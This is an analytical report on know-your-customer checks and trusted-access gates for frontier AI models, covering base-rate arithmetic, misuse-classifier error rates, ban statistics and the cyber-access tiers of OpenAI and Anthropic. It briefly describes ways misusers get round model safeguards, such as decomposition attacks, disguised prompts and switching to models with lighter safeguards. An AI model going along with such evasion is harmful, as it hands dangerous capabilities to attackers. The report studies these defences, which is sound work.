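# Know-your-customer checks and access gating for frontier AI models when misuse is detected late

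## What an access gate is and what its operator has to decide

An access gate is a rule that users must meet certain conditions before they can use an AI model or some of its capabilities. They may have to provide a passport and a live photograph, a company registration number, or a professional certificate, or consent to having their conversations stored. Gates matter mostly for frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers and offer over the internet. The gates cover a narrow set of capabilities that could do serious damage if misused, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, so ordinary use does not require passing one.

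The main tool for gating access to AI models, the know-your-customer (KYC) check, comes from banking. KYC is a provider's duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. Applying it to AI models is difficult because probably very few applicants intend serious harm, and the developer may not notice those who do until long after letting them in.

### Why gate a capability instead of refusing it

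A developer could train the model to refuse, which works when the wording of a request reveals its purpose, as when someone asks for help stealing passwords. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a harder case, in which a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer is useful both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system.

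In computer security, defenders and attackers often make the same requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and who may plan to patch them or to break in. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines a security tester for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware crew typing the same prompt to map a network. OpenAI runs an access gate and Cato distrusts most of them, but both recognize that a prompt may not reveal the user's intent. They disagree about whether a check on the user can reveal it.

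A model that screens requests by their text alone will turn away some defenders and help some attackers, who can break a forbidden question into a series of innocent-looking ones (a decomposition attack). Asking users to explain themselves does not help much, because the explanation comes from the same person as the request. Developers could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, but then vaccine designers would lose it too, and Wybitul notes that many methods for doing this only mask the knowledge.

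Wybitul argues that a gate cannot leave honest users worse off if the developer requires verification only for requests the model would otherwise refuse. They can accept the refusal, as before, or verify and get an answer. The argument is weaker on safety, because attackers who pass verification also get answers the model would otherwise have refused them. Wybitul replies that developers can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how well the checks work, and the paper is a conceptual proposal that does not test it.

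The trade-off changes when a developer requires verification for material the model now gives to everyone, because this improves safety but burdens honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude gate on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that one existing safety filter refuses by mistake. These are shares of queries rather than people, and a virologist would meet the gate throughout the working day.

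### From bank customers to AI models

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, summarise the know-your-customer (KYC) duties of US banks. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the PATRIOT Act of 2001, a bank must identify its customers and the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, assess the risk they pose, and examine the riskier ones more closely. It must also keep monitoring customers after they open an account and report suspicious activity to the government.

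Banking also shows that broad reporting rules can lead to evasion and a great deal of paperwork. Regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money into smaller sums, which is known as structuring. The Cato Institute counts 28 million reports in a single year, at a compliance cost of $59 billion, compared with 275 investigations by the tax authority. That comparison leaves out any crime the rules deterred and any use other agencies made of the reports.

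Shevlane (2022) developed this idea for AI in *Structured Access*. A developer who publishes a model's files gives users both the model and the information needed to modify it, and cannot take either back. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it there, it can set rules on who may use it and for what, monitor compliance, cut off users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI already worked roughly this way with its language model GPT-3, sorting proposed uses into those that were generally safe, those that were forbidden, and those it judged case by case. Shevlane compares the arrangement to laboratories that make DNA to order and have to screen the orders because a customer could be building a weapon.

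Egan and Heim proposed applying KYC one step earlier, to the cloud companies that rent out computing power ("compute"). A customer who wanted enough compute to train a frontier model would have to prove identity and ownership and state a purpose. Egan and Heim were targeting the development of powerful models and set aside questions about their everyday use.

By 2026 the check had moved to the models themselves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described authorisation for dangerous model capabilities as hypothetical, but OpenAI launched a scheme for security work in February 2026 and Anthropic had a three-tier scheme by October. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that US export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access to compute in July 2026.

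### The four stages of a gate

A complete gate has four stages: identity proofing, a purpose check, monitoring after admission, and removal. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats the first two as separate policies, one on who can use the model and one on what they can use it for. Keeping them separate is worthwhile because they fail in different ways.

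Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person or organisation. Wybitul puts the one-time cost at under $2 per user with a commercial service, and expects it to give investigators a trail to follow after an incident and to deter some misuse, since people behave differently under their own names. It also makes a ban harder to escape if the developer practises account linking, which means recognising when several accounts belong to one person or organisation. It cannot reveal intentions, so someone with a valid passport who plans to misuse the model will pass, as will a thief who takes over a verified user's account.

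A purpose check asks whether the applicant has a legitimate use for the restricted capability. The evidence can be a sentence typed into a form or an entry in a professional register. The check should stop people who cannot show a plausible professional setting, but it is weak against a prepared liar. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and the Cato essay predicts that AI checks will filter for candour more than for criminality. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes a case from autumn 2026 that shows how little effort the lie may take. It relays a report by the security firm CrowdStrike on an intruder who raided South Korean banks, after which a chatbot was asked to draft a résumé presenting him as a security researcher and listing the raids among his achievements. The account is second-hand, and nothing in it indicates that he showed the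 résumé to any gatekeeper. Evidence held by a third party, such as an accreditation, is harder to invent. But requiring it shuts out honest researchers in countries where nobody issues the accreditation, and it does not stop accredited professionals who decide to misuse their access.

Monitoring users after admission gives the developer information that no application form contains, namely whole sequences of requests and how far the actual use departs from the stated purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers get, relies on monitoring to catch misuse of stolen credentials. But the evidence can still be ambiguous. An authorised tester's log can look much like an intruder's, and a user who spreads a project over several accounts or providers leaves only a harmless-looking fragment in each. Monitoring is also limited for customers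 with zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of their prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that such customers may face limits on access to its more permissive models. Even with full records, monitoring that runs after the event detects misuse only once it has begun.

Removal, which ends a user's access, is possible only because the model runs on the developer's servers. This is why *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, requires identity, logging and revocation together at its most capable tier. Removal does not recall a working exploit that the model has already written, or stop the user from going to another company or to a model that anyone can download. A gate's displacement is the share of the misusers it turns away who then obtain an equivalent capability elsewhere,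 and a gate with high displacement achieves little.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its security programme, describes the company's checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and as a supplement to other safeguards.

### Two errors, and the terms for measuring them

A gate can admit a misuser, or it can exclude a legitimate user. Every applicant falls into one of four cells.

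| | The gate stops the applicant | The gate admits the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **The applicant intends serious misuse** | Correct decision | Error: a misuser gets in |
| **The applicant is legitimate** | Error: wrongful exclusion | Correct decision |

Sensitivity is the share of misusers (the upper row) whom the check stops. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users (the lower row) whom it stops. Neither rate depends on the number of people in the other row, which is easy to forget when someone calls a check "80% accurate" without saying which group they mean. The base rate is the share of all applicants who intend serious misuse, so it determines how many people are in the upper row relative to the lower one.

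Making a given check stricter usually stops a larger share of both misusers and other users. A different check that uses better evidence can stop more misusers without stopping more of the others.

Wrongful exclusion includes delays and mistaken removals as well as outright refusals. A security team that waits weeks for approval during an attack loses much of the benefit of access, as does a researcher whom the developer admits and then removes by mistake.

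The table leaves out detection delay, the time from the start of misuse to the moment the provider acts on it, because the table covers only the decision whether to admit a user. Two gates that admit the same number of misusers may still allow very different amounts of harm if one provider acts within a day and the other within a year.

One invented example will serve for the arithmetic in later sections. Suppose that 1,000,000 people and organisations apply for a restricted capability and that 10 of them intend serious misuse. The developer has a check that stops 80% of misusers and 2% of legitimate users. In the terms above:

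- the base rate is 10 in 1,000,000
- the sensitivity is 80%
- the false-positive rate is 2%.

These are hypothetical round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and the figures for a real gate could be very different. The example also assumes that every applicant already has a fixed intention when they apply, and it combines identity proofing and the purpose check into a single test. Both rates are hard to measure in practice because an operator cannot look up which row an applicant belongs in.

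### What the operator decides, in order

The operator first has to decide **what to gate**, because that determines how many people face the check. Wybitul suggests splitting a field into categories of knowledge, leaving the basics open, and requiring proof of identity for moderate-risk categories and a professional certificate for high-risk ones. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which list precursors as well as the weapons themselves, suggest that experts can sometimes draw such lines. Some knowledge will be hard to divide this way, since the same step may be essential to both harmless and harmful work. Some activities may need to be prohibited for everyone, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does with extortion and the mass destruction of data.

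The operator must then decide **whom to check**. It may check every user or only those who ask for a restricted category. It may judge applicants on evidence about themselves (individual screening) or by membership of a class (group-level restriction), as with the US directive of June 2026 on foreign nationals. When an organisation passes the check, someone must also decide which of its employees the approval covers.

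**How long to keep logs** depends on the detection delay. If the developer deletes logs after one month, they can't help with misuse discovered in the third month. But longer storage also gives thieves more to steal, and the Cato Institute points out that a thief could use records of which firms are probing which systems as a target list.

The operator has to decide **when to remove** someone, based on how much suspicion is enough. Acting on a weak signal cuts off legitimate users in the middle of their work, while waiting for certainty gives a real misuser more time. The operator can also take intermediate steps. Wybitul proposes closer logging and a safety review for doubtful cases, and outright refusal when confidence in the classification is high.

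The operator's last decision is **how to hear appeals**. An appeal lets rejected applicants present evidence about themselves that the operator lacked, but it can also show a misuser which document was missing. Anthropic lets applicants it has not approved apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, and Wybitul wants manual approval for people whose countries offer no suitable certificate. It is less clear who should rule on appeals. Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in the outcome, and responds that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. The objection still applies if applicants can appeal only to the company that refused them.

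## Estimating how many users intend misuse, and what rarity does to a check

When misusers are very rare, almost everyone a check turns away is a legitimate user, even if the check stops 80% of misusers and only 2% of legitimate users. Catching a few more misusers hardly changes that. The operator therefore needs to know roughly how rare misusers are, which is very hard to measure.

### What a rejection is worth

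In the invented example, 10 of 1,000,000 applicants intend serious misuse, and the check rejects 8 of them. It also rejects 2% of the other 999,990, or about 20,000 people, so about 1 in 2,500 rejected applicants intends serious misuse.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

share of rejected applicants who are misusers = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

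The numerator counts the misusers whom the check stops, and the denominator counts everyone it stops.

Before the check, the odds that a given applicant is a misuser are about 1 to 100,000. A rejection multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 40 here, but misusers are so rare that this raises the odds only to 1 to 2,500.

The result moves as follows when the hypothetical inputs change:

| Change to the example | Misusers rejected | Legitimate users rejected | Correct rejections |
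|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Base rate ten times higher | 80 | about 20,000 | 1 in 250 |
| False-positive rate ten times lower (0.2%) | 8 | about 2,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Both of these | 80 | about 2,000 | 1 in 26 |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 10 | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A higher base rate and a lower false-positive rate improve the share of correct rejections equally, so an operator who watches only that share can't distinguish between them. When the false-positive rate falls, the gate admits 18,000 legitimate users it would otherwise have rejected. When the base rate rises, the gate rejects as many legitimate users as before and admits 20 misusers instead of 2.

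The gate is still useful because it keeps out 8 misusers in 10, cutting their share from 1 in 100,000 applicants to about 1 in 490,000 admitted users. But a rejection is very weak evidence that the applicant intends misuse. It may justify asking for another document, but not treating the applicant as a suspect or passing their name to other companies. At least half the rejections would be correct only if the false-positive rate were 8 in a million or lower.

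### Why false positives set the limit

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Catching only 70% of intrusions at that rate would lower the share to 58%, while catching all of them with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's false alarms should be measured against the number of attacks expected rather than the number of harmless events.

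Axelsson's argument also depends on how people react to alarms. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, and cited research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

The arithmetic also applies to AI accounts, since it works for any kind of event and the invented example has a similar base rate. The unit of analysis is harder to carry over. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event, but conceded that someone impersonating a legitimate user would probably leave more traces than that. An AI account can send thousands of requests, and the provider can combine the evidence across them.

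Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If the provider suspends an account at the first flag, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being suspended. If the provider waits for ten flags, the chance drops to about one in ten million. A misuser who sends 100 harmful requests, 80% of which the classifier catches, would still receive about 80 flags.

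Adding up flags assumes that false flags fall on users at random, so it may not get around Axelsson's limit. In practice, a virologist or a security tester sends suspicious-looking requests all day for honest reasons and would reach ten flags quickly, while a misuser who needs only one answer would never reach ten. Adding up flags therefore helps most with ordinary users, who seldom need the gated capability.

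In Axelsson's installation, a false alarm wastes the security officer's time, so the officer soon learns that the detector is bad. At an access gate, a false alarm mostly harms the applicant instead, and the operator may never find out that the rejection was a mistake.

### How accurate misuse classifiers are

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) measured the error rates of eleven systems that classify prompts. Five were specialised products, and six were general-purpose language models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test set had 990 plainly worded prompts, graded as benign, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions, such as ones in code or wrapped in a story.

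| System | Plainly harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, because the paper's text and its breakdown by type of harm fit only the order given here. LLM Guard, for example, had learned to recognise the style of known tricks and missed nearly every harmful request that was stated plainly.

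If GPT-4's rates on plain prompts applied to the million applicants, about 1 rejection in 1,700 would be correct. Wybitul's false-positive rate of roughly 0.5% for one existing safety filter would give about 1 in 600 at 80% sensitivity. Both are far from Axelsson's standard. LLM Guard's 0.0% doesn't show that it meets the standard either, because the test is too small. The plainly worded part could contain at most 990 harmless prompts, and even with no false positives on all 990, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

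The models in this test are old, and Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic run internally, which may be much better. But the test was easier than a gate's real task in one respect, because a prompt such as "How to create a bomb?" is harmful whoever sends it. GPT-4 caught every plainly worded prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle questions a vaccine designer might also ask.

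Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used its models to study or redesign toxins, mostly without being blocked by its biology classifier. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons. The company concluded that providers cannot settle such cases with a classifier alone and also need evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

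### What a second check adds

A second check can greatly reduce wrongful rejections if its evidence is independent of the first. If the operator adds a check with the same hypothetical rates and rejects only applicants who fail both, the two together stop 64% of misusers (80% of 80%) and 0.04% of legitimate users (2% of 2%). The gate then rejects about 6 misusers and 400 legitimate users, so about 1 rejection in 64 is correct, and 19,600 legitimate users whom the first check alone would have rejected get in. However, the number of misusers admitted rises from 2 to between 3 and 4.

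If the operator instead rejects anyone who fails *either* check, sensitivity rises to 96%, but the false-positive rate almost doubles to 3.96%, and only about 1 rejection in 4,100 is correct. Adding a second check can therefore make the gate stricter or more lenient, depending on how the operator combines the results.

These figures hold only if legitimate users who fail the first check are no more likely than other legitimate users to fail the second, and the same is true of misusers. Two checks that rely on the same document don't meet this condition. If one check requires a professional certificate and the other looks up the employer named on it, an honest researcher from a country that issues no such certificate fails both, and a misuser with a good forgery may pass both.

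Suppose that half of the 20,000 legitimate users who fail the first check do so for a reason that also makes them fail the second. Then 10,000 users fail both checks for that shared reason, and another 200 fail both by chance. Even if the checks remain independent for misusers, only about 1 rejection in 1,600 is correct, instead of 1 in 64, so the overlap removes most of the benefit of the second check. Checks are more likely to be independent when they use different kinds of evidence, such as a document before admission and a pattern of use afterwards.

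### What providers publish about misuse

All these calculations need a base rate, and estimating one requires deciding who counts as a misuser. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers' risk assessments often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that developers specify attributes such as skill, money and time in advance. A state laboratory and a teenager who asks for a password stealer could both count as misusers, but a check that stops one may not stop the other.

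The largest published figures are for banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, and its January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for July to December 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

Misusers almost certainly did not become eight times as common between one half-year and the next. The totals also depend on how many people use the service and how hard the company looks for misuse. They are reported without the number of users, so they cannot be converted into a rate.

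Even with a denominator, the ban totals would not give the base rate, because they include bans for different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy as a ground for a ban, along with breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. The published total of 11.4 million bans is compatible with 1 in 100 being for serious misuse, which would be 114,000 accounts, or 1 in 10,000, which would be 1,140.

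Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. These figures do not give a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of legitimate users, and because many wrongly banned people may never appeal.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 child-safety referrals for the first half of 2026 but no total for banned accounts. The company's threat reports count networks, which are groups of accounts that work together. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the number at over 40 since February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, which covers a ban of August 2026, still gives "more than 40", so this is evidently not a precise running count. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts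 were involved when it announced bans on Russian and Iranian influence operations in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

Threat reports come closer to serious misuse, but their writers choose the cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, so the total number banned for such activity is higher by an unknown amount. The accounts also varied in seriousness, with about two-thirds scoring as low-risk on the researchers' scale in the first half of the year and 44% in the second. The scale can also give a high score to someone with no bad intent, such as a beginner who produces a dangerous exploit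 by accident.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, and proxy services that created thousands of accounts under false identities. The operator of another platform that Anthropic had banned returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks, so one person misusing a model can be counted several times. Investigators may also be unable to tell what a user intended. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even for the biology cases it published, it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

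Ban counts also leave out misuse that the provider never noticed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Without that lead, the ring might have stayed out of OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so a single provider may miss the operation.

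### How to bound a rate without seeing a case

An operator who has found no misuse can still estimate an upper bound on how common it is. If a trusted-access programme has admitted 5,000 users, a share p of such users are misusers, and monitoring catches them all, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. This is the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no misusers would be below 5%. For other group sizes, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of users, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

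The bound covers only misuse that monitoring can detect. If monitoring finds half of all misuse, the bound doubles to 0.12%, and if it finds a tenth, the bound is 0.6%. The operator can estimate this share by having staff imitate misusers, though this covers only the kinds of misuse the staff think of. The operator also has to give monitoring enough time, since a user admitted yesterday has had little chance to be caught.

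Even a bound of 0.12% is loose, because it would allow 1,200 misusers in a million users, while the invented example has 10 in a million applicants. To show that misuse is no more common than 1 in 100,000, an operator would need 300,000 users without a detected case, or 600,000 if monitoring finds half of the cases, so a small programme can't show this.

The 5,000 users have also already passed the gate, so the bound is weaker evidence about applicants. At the example's rates, misusers are about five times as common among applicants as among admitted users, so a bound of 0.12% after the gate corresponds to about 0.6% before it. That conversion requires the check's sensitivity, which the operator doesn't know either. Linked accounts weaken the bound further, since 5,000 accounts belonging to 1,000 people are evidence about only those 1,000.

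A report of no misuse is uninformative without the number of users. Anthropic says that none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved Fable or its Mythos-class models, except for one case of copying a model's capabilities. Good safeguards could explain this, but so could fewer users or better concealment. The report covers only selected cases, so one cannot calculate a bound on the rate of misuse from it.

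### Why applicants differ from ordinary users

Applicants to a gated tier are not a random sample of a service's users, so an operator can't assume that the ungated service's base rate applies to them. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a service has 100 million users and that 20 of them intend serious misuse, or 1 in 5 million. Only 1% of ordinary users apply, because most have no need for the restricted capability. Misusers have more reason to apply, and half of them do. The gate then receives 10 misusers among about a million applicants, or 1 in 100,000, which is the example's base rate and fifty times the rate in the service as a whole.

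Burdensome paperwork can raise the base rate again. If it puts off half of the legitimate applicants and none of the misusers, the base rate doubles to 1 in 50,000, and the share of rejections that are correct doubles to about 1 in 1,250. The gate appears to have improved by that measure, but it has only driven away half a million legitimate users, and counts of rejections don't include them.

Selection can instead lower the base rate of misusers among applicants, because misusers may prefer to avoid the gate. A researcher in Anthropic's report who planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals used only the company's weakest models, which had lighter safeguards. The developer of a reseller platform used another company's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. The misusers who still apply are likely to be the ones with convincing documents, so the check's sensitivity would fall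 too, and a test on careless impostors would overstate it.

The operator can measure part of this by counting how many applicants drop out when it adds a requirement, but it will not know how many of them intended misuse.

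## Checking identity and purpose before granting access

A real gate puts applicants through several checks in turn, from a photograph of a passport to a signature on a contract, rather than the single test in the invented example. Each check gives the operator some information about the applicant, but none shows what the applicant intends to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted-access programmes for security work and publish detailed requirements. OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program.

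### How the two programmes sort applicants

OpenAI launched its programme as a pilot in February 2026, with an automated identity check for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for researchers and teams who needed more permissive models. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

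By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in a web framework. At the ordinary level, GPT-5.5 would not write a program to exploit the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not use it on a live website. At the most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for using the program on a live website.

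In August the company reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. By this measure, Blue access gives a misuser little of the most dangerous help and Red access gives nearly all of it, so Red needs a much better check. The test is the company's own, and it measures how often the model answers, which may differ from how useful the answers are.

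Anthropic's programme had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses, and Specialized Access extends this to critical systems such as power grids. All three relax only the cybersecurity safeguards, so approved users get no extra help with biology.

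The table compares the tiers of both programmes, using the current requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence beyond identity | Main security conditions | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Adults, organisations, governments | Intended defensive work; organisations may have to describe their security capabilities | Hardware security key for individuals | No published cap | None published |
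| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Separate review for advanced work | Single sign-on | No published cap | None published |
| **Anthropic: Defense** | Individuals and organisations | Description of security work | Multi-factor sign-in, weekly replacement of access keys | No default limit | Two days |
| **Anthropic: Red Team** | Organisations only | Accreditations, certificates, public work or redacted test reports | Adds phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices and background checks | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
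| **Anthropic: Specialized** | Organisations only | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of work the Red Team tier can't do | Adds single sign-on and malware protection | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

### The document and the live photograph

An individual applying to Anthropic must show a physical identity document, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. OpenAI runs its checks through Persona, an identity-verification company. These checks cover a government document, know-your-customer checks, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

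A successful check shows that someone who matches the photograph on an apparently genuine document was present when the application was submitted. This makes a stolen passport less useful, because the thief would also have to match the owner's photograph. But the check doesn't show whether the applicant is standing in for someone else, who will use the account next month, or what the applicant's profession is.

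The check takes most applicants a few minutes and requires them to share some sensitive data. It is a much greater burden for someone without an acceptable document, who fails whatever their purpose. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so some people can't take the check.

Both companies also check identity outside their security programmes. In 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API, which lets other software call its models. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* dates the announcement to April 2025, though it loosely describes the rule as covering OpenAI's users in general. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an identity document and a selfie.

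Checking ordinary users is a much less efficient way to find serious misusers. In the hypothetical service with 20 misusers among 100 million users, the example's check would stop 16 misusers and 2 million legitimate users, so only about 1 in 125,000 of the people stopped would intend serious misuse. A broad identity check may still be worthwhile, but only for other reasons, such as preventing fraud or enforcing age limits.

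### Business registration

An organisation has to show that it exists. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation fills in a form, and Persona then emails its contact, asking them to complete a Know Your Business check, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.

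A match in the company register shows that the organisation exists, but the applicant may have no authority to speak for it, since anyone can copy a public registration number. Anthropic therefore accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and wants that account to use the organisation's own email domain where it has one. This ties the applicant to the organisation, provided nobody has broken into its email.

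Someone intent on misuse can also register a company. Anthropic requires small testing firms without a recognised accreditation to have been registered for at least one year. An attacker would then have to register a company a year ahead or buy an existing one, which should put off opportunists more than a patient, well-funded group. The rule also shuts out honest new firms that have no accreditation yet. Anthropic's list of what applicants should prepare does not mention a firm's owners, whom a bank would have to identify, although Anthropic may ask for more during the review.

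When a check on a company includes scanning one person's face, a mix-up over who that person should be could stop the company from being verified. In an unconfirmed account on OpenAI's forum, *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a user describes how an employee started their company's check but scanned the identity document of its authorised representative. The faces didn't match, the check failed, and the user says nobody at the company could start it again.

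### Evidence of professional work

The purpose check becomes demanding at this point, and Anthropic describes it in most detail for its Red Team tier. An established testing firm needs only one of several proofs in its own name. These include membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams; a testing accreditation such as CREST; or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

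A smaller firm without any of these has to supply everything on a longer list:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a client reference, redacted test report or redacted statement of work from the past 12 months.

A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems with permission, must document the company's security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show certificates, public work or a redacted report.

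Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The sort of chatbot-written résumé that Avis describes would therefore fail. The names on the evidence must also match the applicant's, which makes it harder to use someone else's evidence.

All this evidence establishes competence best, and a skilled attacker can also pass an exam in offensive security or earn credit for finding a flaw. The check should therefore work better against novices than against experts. Expert misusers may be able to do the most with a permissive model, but they may also gain less from it because they need less help. Neither company publishes data that would show which effect is larger.

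The evidence also covers the organisation more than its staff. Anthropic limits the upper two tiers to people on the team named in the application, and requires the organisation to attest that it does background checks. One approval can cover up to 75 people, so the reliability of the access check depends on how well the employer vets them.

Applicants for Specialized Access answer a more useful question about purpose than applicants for the other tiers. They must list the activities they can't accomplish with Red Team Access, so they have to justify the extra capability itself, and a reviewer who knows the field can judge whether the answer makes sense. Reading these answers takes a lot of reviewer time, and Anthropic sets no target time for the reviews.

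OpenAI's criteria are less clear. In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It now also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That is a judgement about how much good the applicant could do, and it may count against a small hospital's security team even if the team poses no more risk than a large vendor's. There may be good reasons to favour some defenders while access is scarce, but this is a different decision from screening out misusers. An operator should record the two separately so it can tell whether it refused an applicant as too dangerous or as less important.

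### Security conditions on the account

A verified account is worth stealing, so both companies restrict how members sign in. OpenAI requires individual members to use a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. Phishers can't steal a passkey by tricking the user into typing it on a fake website.

OpenAI tightened its account security requirement in steps. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) gave individual members who used its most permissive models until 1 June to turn on a setting that disables passwords and recovery by email or text message. They could still use a passkey stored in software. OpenAI then announced that from 1 September every individual member would need a hardware-backed passkey, which is stored on a physical security key. Its current guidance gives existing members until 1 October.

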